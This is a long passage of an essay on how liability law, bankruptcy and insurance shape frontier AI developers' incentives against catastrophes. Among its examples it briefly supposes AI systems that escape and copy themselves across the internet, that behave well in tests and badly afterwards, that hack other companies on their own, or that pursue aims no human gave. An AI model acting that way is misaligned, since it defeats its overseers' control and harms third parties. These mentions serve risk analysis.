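| Harm | Most that victims could collect | Priced share |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion | 2% |
| Human extinction | nothing | 0% |

After human extinction there would be no claimants and no court. For the other harms, any doubt about whether the developer would be held liable lowers its priced share further. If the developer had a 15% chance of losing in court, as in the earlier example of misuse under negligence law, its share of the $10 trillion harm would be 0.3%.

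### Releases, emergency measures and the legal standard

The same limit affects the decision to release a system. The developer in the example expects a release to cost it about $4.0 billion ($3.0 billion for safety and $1.0 billion in expected damages), so it will go ahead if it expects to earn more than that. But at this level of safety, the expected cost to society, including the developer, is $53 billion. If the release earned the developer $10 billion and benefited nobody else, society would lose $43 billion on average. Large benefits to other people might make the release worthwhile, but the developer would go ahead even without them.

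The incentive to limit the damage is weaker still. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the effect of being judgment-proof depends largely on what kind of precaution the injurer can take. For example, the developer might be able to spend $1 billion on emergency measures, such as a way to find and shut down escaped copies of its model, that would halve the harm to $5 trillion. At a 0.5% risk, this would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion, but it would save the developer nothing, because it would lose its whole $200 billion either way. Liability for damages would give the developer a reason to pay for emergency measures only if those measures might bring the harm below $200 billion.

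Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a developer that takes reasonable care avoids damages entirely under negligence, while under strict liability care only reduces the damages it expects to pay. In the example, a careless developer would face $4.0 billion in safety spending and expected damages, so it would rather spend $3.9 billion on safety if a court would accept that as reasonable care. The risk would then fall to about 0.2%, lower than under strict liability.

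But if courts required the ideal $6.9 billion, the developer would go back to spending $3.0 billion and risk being held liable. Meeting the standard would be cheaper only if the developer had more than about $3.7 trillion in assets. So when defendants can't pay in full, a demanding standard may produce less safety than a modest one.

This weakens the case for strict liability in the disasters its supporters worry about most. But it doesn't reverse that case, because negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell how much care was reasonable. Even then, negligence gives a careful developer no financial reason to hold back a release.

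### What claimants could actually collect

A company is legally separate from its owners. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into their shares, but the company's creditors usually can't take their homes or other investments. This makes it much easier to raise money from people who will never run the company. It also leaves victims to bear any losses the company can't pay for. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay, but they generally want evidence of abuse, such as an owner who mixed the company's money with his own.

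Claimants have to collect from the company's assets, which may be worth far less than its shares were before the disaster. A company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect. A disaster that created trillions of dollars of claims would probably also drive away customers and lead governments to shut down the company's models. Investors would then expect few profits, and any profits would go to the victims first, so the shares would become nearly worthless.

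The developer also could not easily sell new shares to pay the victims. If it owed $10 trillion and had $200 billion, an investor who put in another $50 billion would be giving that money to its creditors.

A bankruptcy court might give victims shares in a reorganised company that keeps trading, instead of selling everything it owns. If the business survived, claimants could then collect more than its cash. Trout is doubtful about AI start-ups in particular, because most of what they own is algorithms, brands and know-how, which are often hard to sell after a default. Much of the rest of their value lies in their staff, who can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses.

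Anthropic has much more money than most start-ups. According to the draft prospectus for its first public share sale, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses on the blog thezvi, it had $112.4 billion of cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion of short-term investments on 30 June 2026, about $131.7 billion in total. But it had agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that he quotes, and it can't cancel most of these deals. It owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

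These payments are not all due now, and they buy the computing power that Anthropic needs to earn its revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If a disaster stopped that revenue, Anthropic could struggle to make the payments. An American company in bankruptcy can abandon a contract, but the other party can then claim its losses alongside the other creditors.

If cloud companies and victims each claimed a total of $200 billion, and all the claims ranked equally, Anthropic's $131.7 billion would pay each creditor about 33 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive about $66 billion. If the victims' claims came to $10 trillion instead, they would receive nearly all of the money, about $129 billion, but only 1.3 cents on the dollar. Lenders with a legal right to particular assets, such as a data centre, would take those assets first.

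### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of Character.AI is a small real example. The company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. In 2024 Google licensed its technology and hired its founders. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the licensing deal was worth $2.7 billion.

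Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises a business while it reorganises or sells itself, on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and its liabilities each at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint. It still faced investigations by American states and foreign regulators, and private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had also sued it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google had agreed earlier in the year to settle several families' cases.

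Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI failed. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because computing power and skilled staff cost far more than users and advertisers paid. *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* (Archer, 2026) reports that the company blamed both operating and legal costs. With losses that large, it might well have failed even if nobody had sued.

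Disney hired 66 of the AI company's 86 employees and will reportedly pay them $180 million over three years (Realtid, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*). It offered the company only $20 million, for a licence to its technology. The $180 million pays for future work, so the company's creditors had no right to it. But the comparison suggests how much of an AI company's value can leave with its employees before claimants can reach it. Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had made the business less attractive to other bidders.

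Character.AI announced the winning bids on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won its licence and some of the company's own legal claims for $20 million. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

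Together the two bids include $44.7 million in cash, less than 5% of the 2023 valuation. Creditors will share what remains after the costs of the bankruptcy. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer could then run the app without taking on the old lawsuits, and claimants would have to seek money from the sale proceeds, any insurance or other defendants. The judge did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, but the court may consider them later.

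Character.AI lost most of its value over three years without a catastrophe, and it also lost its founders and most of its staff in that time. A developer that had just caused a disaster would be selling its assets more urgently, and would probably have fewer bidders.

### Are the largest developers rich enough?

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem with large AI developers' incentives. He asks whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt them, a figure he chose because it is roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets when he wrote in 2025, so they could pay. He thought many start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now has more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments.

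He considered Elon Musk's company xAI safer than most start-ups, partly because of Musk's personal fortune of about $374 billion. That seems too generous, because limited liability would normally prevent victims from collecting from that fortune unless Musk had guaranteed xAI's debts or chose to rescue the company.

Trout also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Similarly, in the model above, raising the developer's recoverable assets from $200 billion to $220 billion increases its safety spending by only about $95 million and lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.45%.

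The extra $20 billion makes little difference because both totals are tiny beside $10 trillion in harm, so it doesn't show that the developer has enough at stake. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover it, but a disaster could be far larger. His argument works well for a $20 billion accident at Microsoft. In a $10 trillion disaster, even a company with $1 trillion of recoverable assets could pay only 10% of the damages.

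A better reason for optimism is that owners have more to lose than claimants can collect. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), whose work Trout discusses, note that owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If the developer has $200 billion of recoverable assets and its owners expect another $800 billion in future profits, a disaster that ended the company would cost them $1 trillion. They would then spend $4.6 billion on safety, as in the third row of the table above, instead of $3.0 billion, even though victims could still collect only $200 billion. If the disaster did only $200 billion of harm but still destroyed the company, the owners would lose five times as much as the victims and might take more care than society would want.

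This survival motive can also make a firm less careful. Evans and Gilpatric find that a firm takes more care if its main danger is being sued into bankruptcy, but less if its main danger is running out of money through ordinary business losses. In the second case, each dollar spent on safety brings failure closer, and the firm may take even less care than it would because of its limited assets alone. Character.AI, which was losing over $8 million a month, looks like the second kind of firm. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of fixed commitments could end up in the same position if its sales disappointed.

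Trout cites evidence that airlines and other firms with thin profit margins have worse safety records. He notes that this fits the theory, but that it could also be because these firms have less money to spend on safety.

### When a nearly bankrupt firm is too careful

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) shows that a firm that an accident could bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little. Suppose, for example, that a firm with $10 million faces a 50% chance of causing a $12 million accident, which would leave it with nothing, and that it can reduce the chance to 43% by spending $1 million. This would be a waste for society, because it prevents only $840,000 of expected harm. But the firm will spend the money, because doing so raises the amount it expects to keep from $5 million (a 50% chance of keeping $10 million) to $5.13 million (a 57% chance of keeping $9 million).

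This happens because money the firm spends on care might otherwise have gone to claimants, as Shavell (2005) explains in a later paper on minimum asset requirements. This makes care cheaper for the firm. If it has a 50% chance of losing everything, each dollar it spends on care effectively costs it 50 cents.

The discount is much smaller for rare disasters. At a 0.5% risk, a dollar of care still costs the developer 99.5 cents. If the safety money comes out of the $200 billion in the earlier example, the developer still chooses a risk of about 0.5%. Beard's result is therefore a good reason not to assume that every firm near bankruptcy is careless, but it gives little reason to expect more care against an AI catastrophe that the developer considers unlikely. Trout also notes that the effect applies only to care that makes an accident less probable, so it doesn't extend to emergency measures.

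### Evidence from polluting industries

Nobody can yet test these theories on AI catastrophes, but Trout finds strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental liability. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that large companies tended to leave hazardous production to small firms with few assets. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that environmental outcomes in oil and gas drilling improved when producers had to carry insurance.

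Large companies have also rearranged their business to avoid liability. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries. Similarly, a rich technology company might buy access to a risky AI system from a poorly financed start-up instead of building it itself. If the system caused a disaster, victims would find it harder to reach the rich company's assets.

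The firms with the weakest incentives in these studies were mostly small, so the results don't apply directly to a developer with $200 billion. In Shavell's model, however, incentives depend on the size of a firm's assets relative to the harm it could cause. A driller with $1 million that could do $50 million of damage can cover only 2% of it, the same share as a developer with $200 billion facing a $10 trillion disaster.

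### Ways to put more at stake

One remedy Shavell considers is for the government to bar companies from a dangerous activity unless they have a minimum amount of assets. This would exclude some companies that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of losses, but have expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners with less, even if they would willingly pay the $100,000. For AI, a minimum of $10 trillion would exclude every developer. Trout adds that raising the minimum would bring more firms close to failure, since a firm that fell below it would have to close.

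Another option is to extend liability to parent companies, or to others with assets and some control over the developer. The families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which joined the settlements. If a partner with $800 billion shared liability with the developer in the example, victims could collect up to $1 trillion, and the priced share of the $10 trillion harm would rise from 2% to 10%. But if liability depended on control, the partner would have a reason to stay out of the developer's safety decisions, even when its advice might be useful.

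Safety regulation and criminal penalties don't depend on the developer's wealth. A regulator could require the full $6.9 billion of safety spending before a release, if it knew this was the right amount, and the threat of prison might deter an executive whose company had no assets left to lose. But neither would make the developer pay for the harm that regulation failed to prevent.

Insurance could make a developer bear the cost of harms larger than its assets, but the developer has little reason to buy it. At a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, a fair premium for $10 trillion of cover would be $50 billion, and $49 billion would pay for losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm that cares only about its expected costs will buy no cover. A legislature would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, and insurers would have to be able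 to provide it.

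## What insurers will cover and where cover stops

A liability insurer promises to pay the damages its customer owes, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium. Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, so a court award often affects a company only through its insurer.

Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a disaster, and an insurer covers the first $20 billion of damages. The fair premium, which just covers what the insurer expects to pay, is 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer notices, the premium falls to $50 million.

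A yearly bill matters because executives often leave after a few years. A chief executive who expects to stay for five years has about a 97.5% chance of leaving before the disaster happens, but the premium appears in the accounts every year she is there. Trout describes this as drawing the loss forward. A $100 million bill is also harder to ignore than a very small chance of a very large loss. Trout cites research showing that people, including managers, often treat such a chance as if it were zero.

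For this to work, the insurer must be able to estimate the risk and see how careful the developer is. It also needs enough money to pay after a disaster, because otherwise it has little reason to charge for the whole loss.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, applied it to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI fails three of the criteria outright: how often losses happen, how large they could be, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as its customer does. It has difficulty meeting most of the others. That assessment covers ordinary business uses, and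 catastrophic harm is harder to insure by almost every criterion.

Car insurers know how often 19-year-olds crash because millions of them have driven, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Ordinary AI claims are becoming common. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS takes from Testudo, a British AI insurer. But insurers can learn very little from copyright suits about the chance of an engineered pandemic.

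The data also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago involve agents that could only handle tasks an eighth as long. The paper suggests using safety test results in place of the missing claims data, much as cyber insurers can learn from hired hackers who try to break into a customer's network. This seems sensible for routine mistakes, which tend to show up in testing, but it is less reliable for a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Also, a test of whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen doesn't show how many people will try.

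If informed people put the yearly chance of the disaster anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, the fair premium for $20 billion of cover could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million. Insurers bidding for the contract also face the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder gets the business and is probably the one that underestimated the risk most. Trout notes that experienced insurers charge more for uncertain risks, which helps protect them from underpricing. But a developer that believes its systems are safe will think the price far too high and go without cover if it can.

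CSIS considers the most fundamental problem to be that an insurer usually can't see which models a business runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. If the insurer charges careful and careless customers the same, the careless ones have more reason to buy, a problem called adverse selection. Insurers should find it easier to check a handful of developers than the thousands of businesses that use their models. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as thezvi notes, and an insurer could ask for similar access.

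The third failed criterion is the size of the largest possible loss. A fire insurer knows that a house fire can't cost much more than rebuilding the house. The loss from a biological attack, or from a system that copies itself across the internet, has no such ceiling. An insurer can cap its own loss by writing a limit into the policy, but the developer bears any loss above that limit if it can pay, and otherwise the victims do.

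Insurers also need to predict the law, since a liability policy pays only what the customer legally owes. In the invented figures used earlier, victims of misuse had a 15% chance of winning under negligence and a 50% chance under the Future of Life Institute's model bill. For the $20 billion policy, the fair premium would be $15 million a year under negligence and $50 million under the bill. An insurer that sold the policy at $15 million would lose money on average if the bill passed and applied to harm the policy already covered.

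### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance is cheap when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects about 100 claims, costing $1 billion. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will rarely be far from 100, so $1.3 billion will cover them in more than 99 years out of 100.

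Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that a fault in the model hits all of them. The expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. If it collected $1.3 billion a year and spent none of it, it would need about 77 years to save $100 billion, and the fault might come in the second year.

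Aon, a large insurance broker, says insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from the same mistake. Insurers call these correlated losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers, and they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise when one of these providers fails.

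Insurers usually deal with large losses by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance, from companies that cover unrelated risks around the world, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. But a fault in a popular AI model could hurt businesses in both places at once, so spreading the risk across countries would help much less. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and pandemics, which private insurers have also struggled to cover.

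Correlation affects a developer's own insurance slightly differently. If its model fails everywhere, the developer may face all of those claims itself, but its insurer must pay only up to the limit of one policy, a loss it could plan for. However, the same insurer may also insure thousands of the developer's customers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that a disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. An insurer's investments would probably lose value just as the claims arrived.

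### The market in late 2026

Most businesses that use AI have some insurance for it that they didn't ask for. An older policy that covers bodily injury, for example, may cover an injury that a chatbot helped to cause, because the policy doesn't exclude chatbots. Insurers call this silent cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Since insurers never priced these risks, the premiums give nobody a reason to be careful with AI.

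Insurers are now removing some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the American industry uses. Its new exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The main one, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, as the National Law Review explains. Another applies to harm from a company's products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion in several kinds of specialist policy. It may rule out almost any claim in which somebody used, built or installed AI. Verisk is considering more exclusions for AI agents.

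By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers file separately in each state, so this total, an average of about 48 per state, overstates the retreat. More than 60 insurers filed in 2026, according to CSIS, which cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. A filing also only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest insurers, can use the standard exclusions but won't necessarily add one to every customer's next policy.

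Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to AI exclusions. In October, Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes over what policies cover. He warned that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so its objection isn't surprising, but it controls enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously.

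Some insurers have started to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI before agreeing to cover them. Newer specialists include Testudo, Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. A former Anthropic employee co-founded the last of these, and Trout works there. CSIS puts the highest limits on such policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

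CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the use of AI, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. That may be true of a hospital or a bank, but exclusions don't necessarily weaken the incentive to be careful. Once its insurer excludes AI accidents, a business with enough money to pay for one bears the whole cost, whereas under silent cover it paid the same premium however it used AI. Losing cover does more harm when the business can't pay, because victims then go uncompensated.

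### What a frontier developer can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. It also reported that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds to pay future claims (as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). This self-insurance might make OpenAI better able to pay victims, but no outsider would judge its safety and set a premium accordingly.

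George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says that the biggest AI companies could afford billions of dollars of cover and would gladly buy it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he gains from saying cover is scarce, but buyers have reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses. The warning is some evidence that cover is limited, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it and would have liked to tell investors that it had full cover. It doesn't prove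 that insurance will fall short, since companies include such warnings partly so that shareholders can't complain later.

OpenAI has also filed for a share offering, but it did so confidentially (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so the public got no equivalent statement from that filing.

A $50 million policy is tiny compared with Anthropic's cash and short-term investments of more than $130 billion. Developers may still want one, because it shows regulators and investors that an outside company has examined the risk and is willing to cover some of it. Before covering a system, insurers often run simulations to estimate how often it makes errors. This kind of audit could catch many ordinary faults, but an insurer with only $50 million at stake has little reason to investigate how a model might cause a disaster. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.5%, the insurer's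 expected loss is $250,000 a year, and it would make no business sense to spend more than that investigating it. With a $20 billion limit, the expected loss is $100 million a year, which would pay for a large team of researchers.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurers have sometimes done a lot for safety. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and fire insurers set up the National Fire Protection Association two years later. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Each carmaker has only a weak reason to fund research that its rivals can copy, while insurers save money when any of their customers' cars becomes safer.

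Trout builds his argument on cases like these, and asks when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can make customers pay the first part of each loss, charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or refuse to pay if they break the policy's terms. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect if it makes customers more careful than they would have been without it.

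He argues that this can happen only if something was already distorting the customer's decisions. A perfectly informed, rational company that can pay for all the harm it causes doesn't need an insurer to make it careful. A judgment-proof company does have distorted incentives, but it will buy enough cover only if the law requires it. Insurers can also help with overconfidence, short-sighted management, and safety research that benefits a developer's competitors as much as the developer itself. They might also address the problem of shared reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole industry, and one careless AI developer could hurt the others in the same way.

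Trout doubts that premiums alone will fix the distortions caused by the race for market share, because each developer would face much the same choice between safety and speed as before. But an insurer that covers several rivals doesn't care which of them wins, so it could refuse to insure any that fell below a minimum safety standard.

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but that the market won't bring this about by itself. He proposes a narrow mandate that would require the largest developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. The mandate wouldn't allow a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself. He thinks a broad mandate with low coverage limits would be worse, since it could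 spread the insurer's attention over thousands of small risks, including many that customers already give developers a reason to prevent.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they give cases, which Trout summarises, of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, failed to cooperate, or charged too little because they wanted more customers. Some insurers encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. In 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the lessons of cyber insurance to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They had also written with Daniel Woods about how legal privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential, undermines cybersecurity. If lawyers run the investigation after a hack, for example, the company may be safer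 in court, but other companies learn less about how to prevent the next hack.

CSIS wants more AI insurance but finds the history of cyber insurance discouraging. The market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without finding a reliable way to check whether customers' security was good. Yet CSIS also says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. Both could be true, because a company may install whatever its insurer asks for and still be easy to hack if nobody checks its answers on the insurer's questionnaire.

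The cyber evidence counts more heavily against ordinary AI policies than against Trout's proposal. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to study each one, but an insurer with five developers and multibillion-dollar limits could. But the insurers in the success stories had plenty of fires and car crashes to learn from, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes might go for decades without a claim. Meanwhile, managers could easily cut the inspection budget or lower the premium, and the accounts would look better if they did. Trout answers that regulators make insurers plan for rare losses, which probably makes them more patient than AI start-ups. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would be enough to prevent those cuts.

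An insurer is also unlikely to demand more safety than the law does. Under a negligence rule, if courts would accept $3.9 billion of safety spending as reasonable care, the insurer saves nothing when a developer spends $6.9 billion instead. Trout accepts that insurers will rarely reward care well above the legal standard. He thinks insurance works best when victims don't have to prove fault, because the insurer then has a financial stake in every accident the developer causes and less to gain from hiring skilled lawyers.

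David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested a different approach based on directors-and-officers insurance, which companies buy to protect their executives from personal liability. If executives ignored a safety problem that staff had reported internally, an insurer might use the report to deny them this protection. Fear of losing it could push executives to act on such reports, but could also lead them to discourage staff from making them.

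### An insurer can be judgment-proof too

Even a perfect insurer can only price the harm it has agreed to pay for. Return to the developer with $200 billion of recoverable assets that could cause a $10 trillion disaster, and suppose it is certain to be liable. If a law made it buy cover of L on top of its own assets, and the insurer could see its care and charged the fair premium, the developer would choose its safety spending, x, to minimise

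x + p(x) · (A + L)

as long as A + L was less than the harm. Here p(x) · L is the premium and p(x) · A is what the developer expects to lose itself. A dollar of cover therefore has the same effect on safety as a dollar of extra assets:

| Cover on top of the developer's assets | Fair premium | Safety spending | Risk of the disaster | Priced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $3.00 billion | 0.50% | 2% |
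| $50 million | $250,000 | $3.00 billion | 0.50% | 2% |
| $20 billion | $91 million | $3.09 billion | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| $800 billion | $800 million | $4.61 billion | 0.10% | 10% |
| $9.8 trillion | $980 million | $6.91 billion | 0.01% | 100% |

A $50 million policy would raise safety spending by about $250,000, which rounds to zero in the table. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but they accept that the worst risks need other arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds or government support. Even a $20 billion limit would raise the priced share of this disaster by only 0.2 percentage points.

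The effect of insurance also depends on which losses the policy covers. Cover for the first $20 billion pays for losses that the developer would otherwise bear itself. If the insurer couldn't see how careful the developer was, the developer would have less reason to be careful than with no insurance. Cover for damages above $200 billion doesn't have this disadvantage, because the developer was never going to pay them. So a mandate meant to prevent catastrophes should leave developers to pay for smaller accidents themselves.

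The insurer may also be unable to pay. Suppose an insurer sells $50 billion of cover against a disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance, but could raise only $10 billion before going bankrupt. The fair premium is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, because its owners also have limited liability. It could charge $15 million and still make a profit. A developer that wanted only to satisfy a legal mandate would buy this policy. Halving the risk would then save the developer perhaps $7.5 million a year in premiums, instead of the $25 million it would save if premiums were fair.

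Regulators try to stop insurers from selling cover they can't pay out on. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so such losses should ruin an insurer no more than about once in 200 years. An insurer could meet that standard and still be ruined by a disaster with a yearly chance of one in 1,000. The rule works well for storms and car crashes, but for AI a regulator would also have to ask whether the insurer could still pay after the disaster it had insured, and might have to rely on the developer's estimate of how likely that disaster was.

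### How policies treat misuse and a system's own acts

A terrorist can't insure himself against the damages from his own attack. Trout remarks that insurers will never replace the police. But a developer can insure its liability for carelessly helping the terrorist, since it didn't intend the attack. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance may not be enough to cover liability from misuse by third parties or from its models' own behaviour.

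The standard exclusions mostly don't distinguish between a person misusing AI and an AI acting on its own. Whether a model gives an attacker instructions or an agent breaks into a hospital's computers by itself, an insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The National Law Review notes that "arising out of" often covers more than businesspeople expect, and AI need not be the only cause.

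Policies written specially for AI differ more, and the wording of some might leave losses from misalignment uncovered. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A scammer's use of a model would probably fall outside that purpose, and so might an agent's decision to hack another company during a test. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models. One policy defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives". Read literally, it might not cover a system that had started to pursue an aim no human gave it.

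Many liability policies cover only an "occurrence", typically defined as an accident, and an insurer could also argue that harm caused by an AI was not an accident because the company deployed it intentionally. A court might reject this argument because the company did not intend to hurt anyone. Still, a developer that expects years of litigation over coverage has less protection than the policy limit suggests.

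## What developers and investors personally stand to lose

After human extinction, nobody could sue an AI developer or claim on its insurance. But the people who run the company would die too, and they presumably want to live. According to the shared-fate argument, this is enough to deter them without the threat of a lawsuit, because nobody profits from a disaster that kills them.

The strongest form of the shared-fate argument is that fear of death can deter recklessness even when damages and premiums don't. A chief executive can't shift her own death onto an insurer or her customers, or escape it through bankruptcy. The catastrophe would kill her even if nobody could prove she had been careless, and even if she had already retired. Air passengers, who can't inspect the engines, rely similarly on the pilot being on the plane with them.

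Extinction would kill Sam Altman too, and he called even a 10% risk of it by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity.

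It is easy to confuse how much of the total loss falls on the developer with whether fear of that loss is enough to stop the developer.

### Less than a millionth of the loss

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if everybody died, Anthropic's staff would account for less than one millionth of the deaths. Even fewer people make the final decision to release a system. If ten people make it, they would account for about one in 820 million of the deaths.

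At $14.2 million each, the lives of 5,300 employees are valued at about $75 billion, less than half of what the developer with $200 billion of recoverable assets could lose in court. In the earlier model of safety spending, a company that cared only about its employees' lives, at that value, would spend about $2.0 billion and stop when the risk of extinction had fallen to 1.3%. That would still mean about 109 million expected deaths (1.3% of everyone alive).

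Shared fate does even less to prevent disasters that most people survive. Suppose a founder values his own survival at $20 billion and is as likely to die in a disaster as anyone else:

| Harm | Equivalent in deaths | Founder's chance of being among the dead | What that chance costs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | about 140 | 1 in 59 million | about $340 |
| $200 billion | about 14,000 | 1 in 580,000 | about $34,000 |
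| $10 trillion | about 704,000 | 1 in 12,000 | about $1.7 million |
| Human extinction | everyone | certain | $20 billion |

A rich founder may be safer than this because he could leave a city during an epidemic or pay for better protection. So for a $10 trillion disaster, fear for his own life adds almost nothing to the 2% priced share from damages.

### Why a tiny share can still deter

A pilot with 199 other people on board bears only 0.5% of the loss of life in a crash, but she will still refuse to fly a plane she thinks is unsafe. She compares her own possible death with what she would gain from taking off, perhaps an evening at home instead of in an airport hotel. The number of passengers doesn't affect this comparison.

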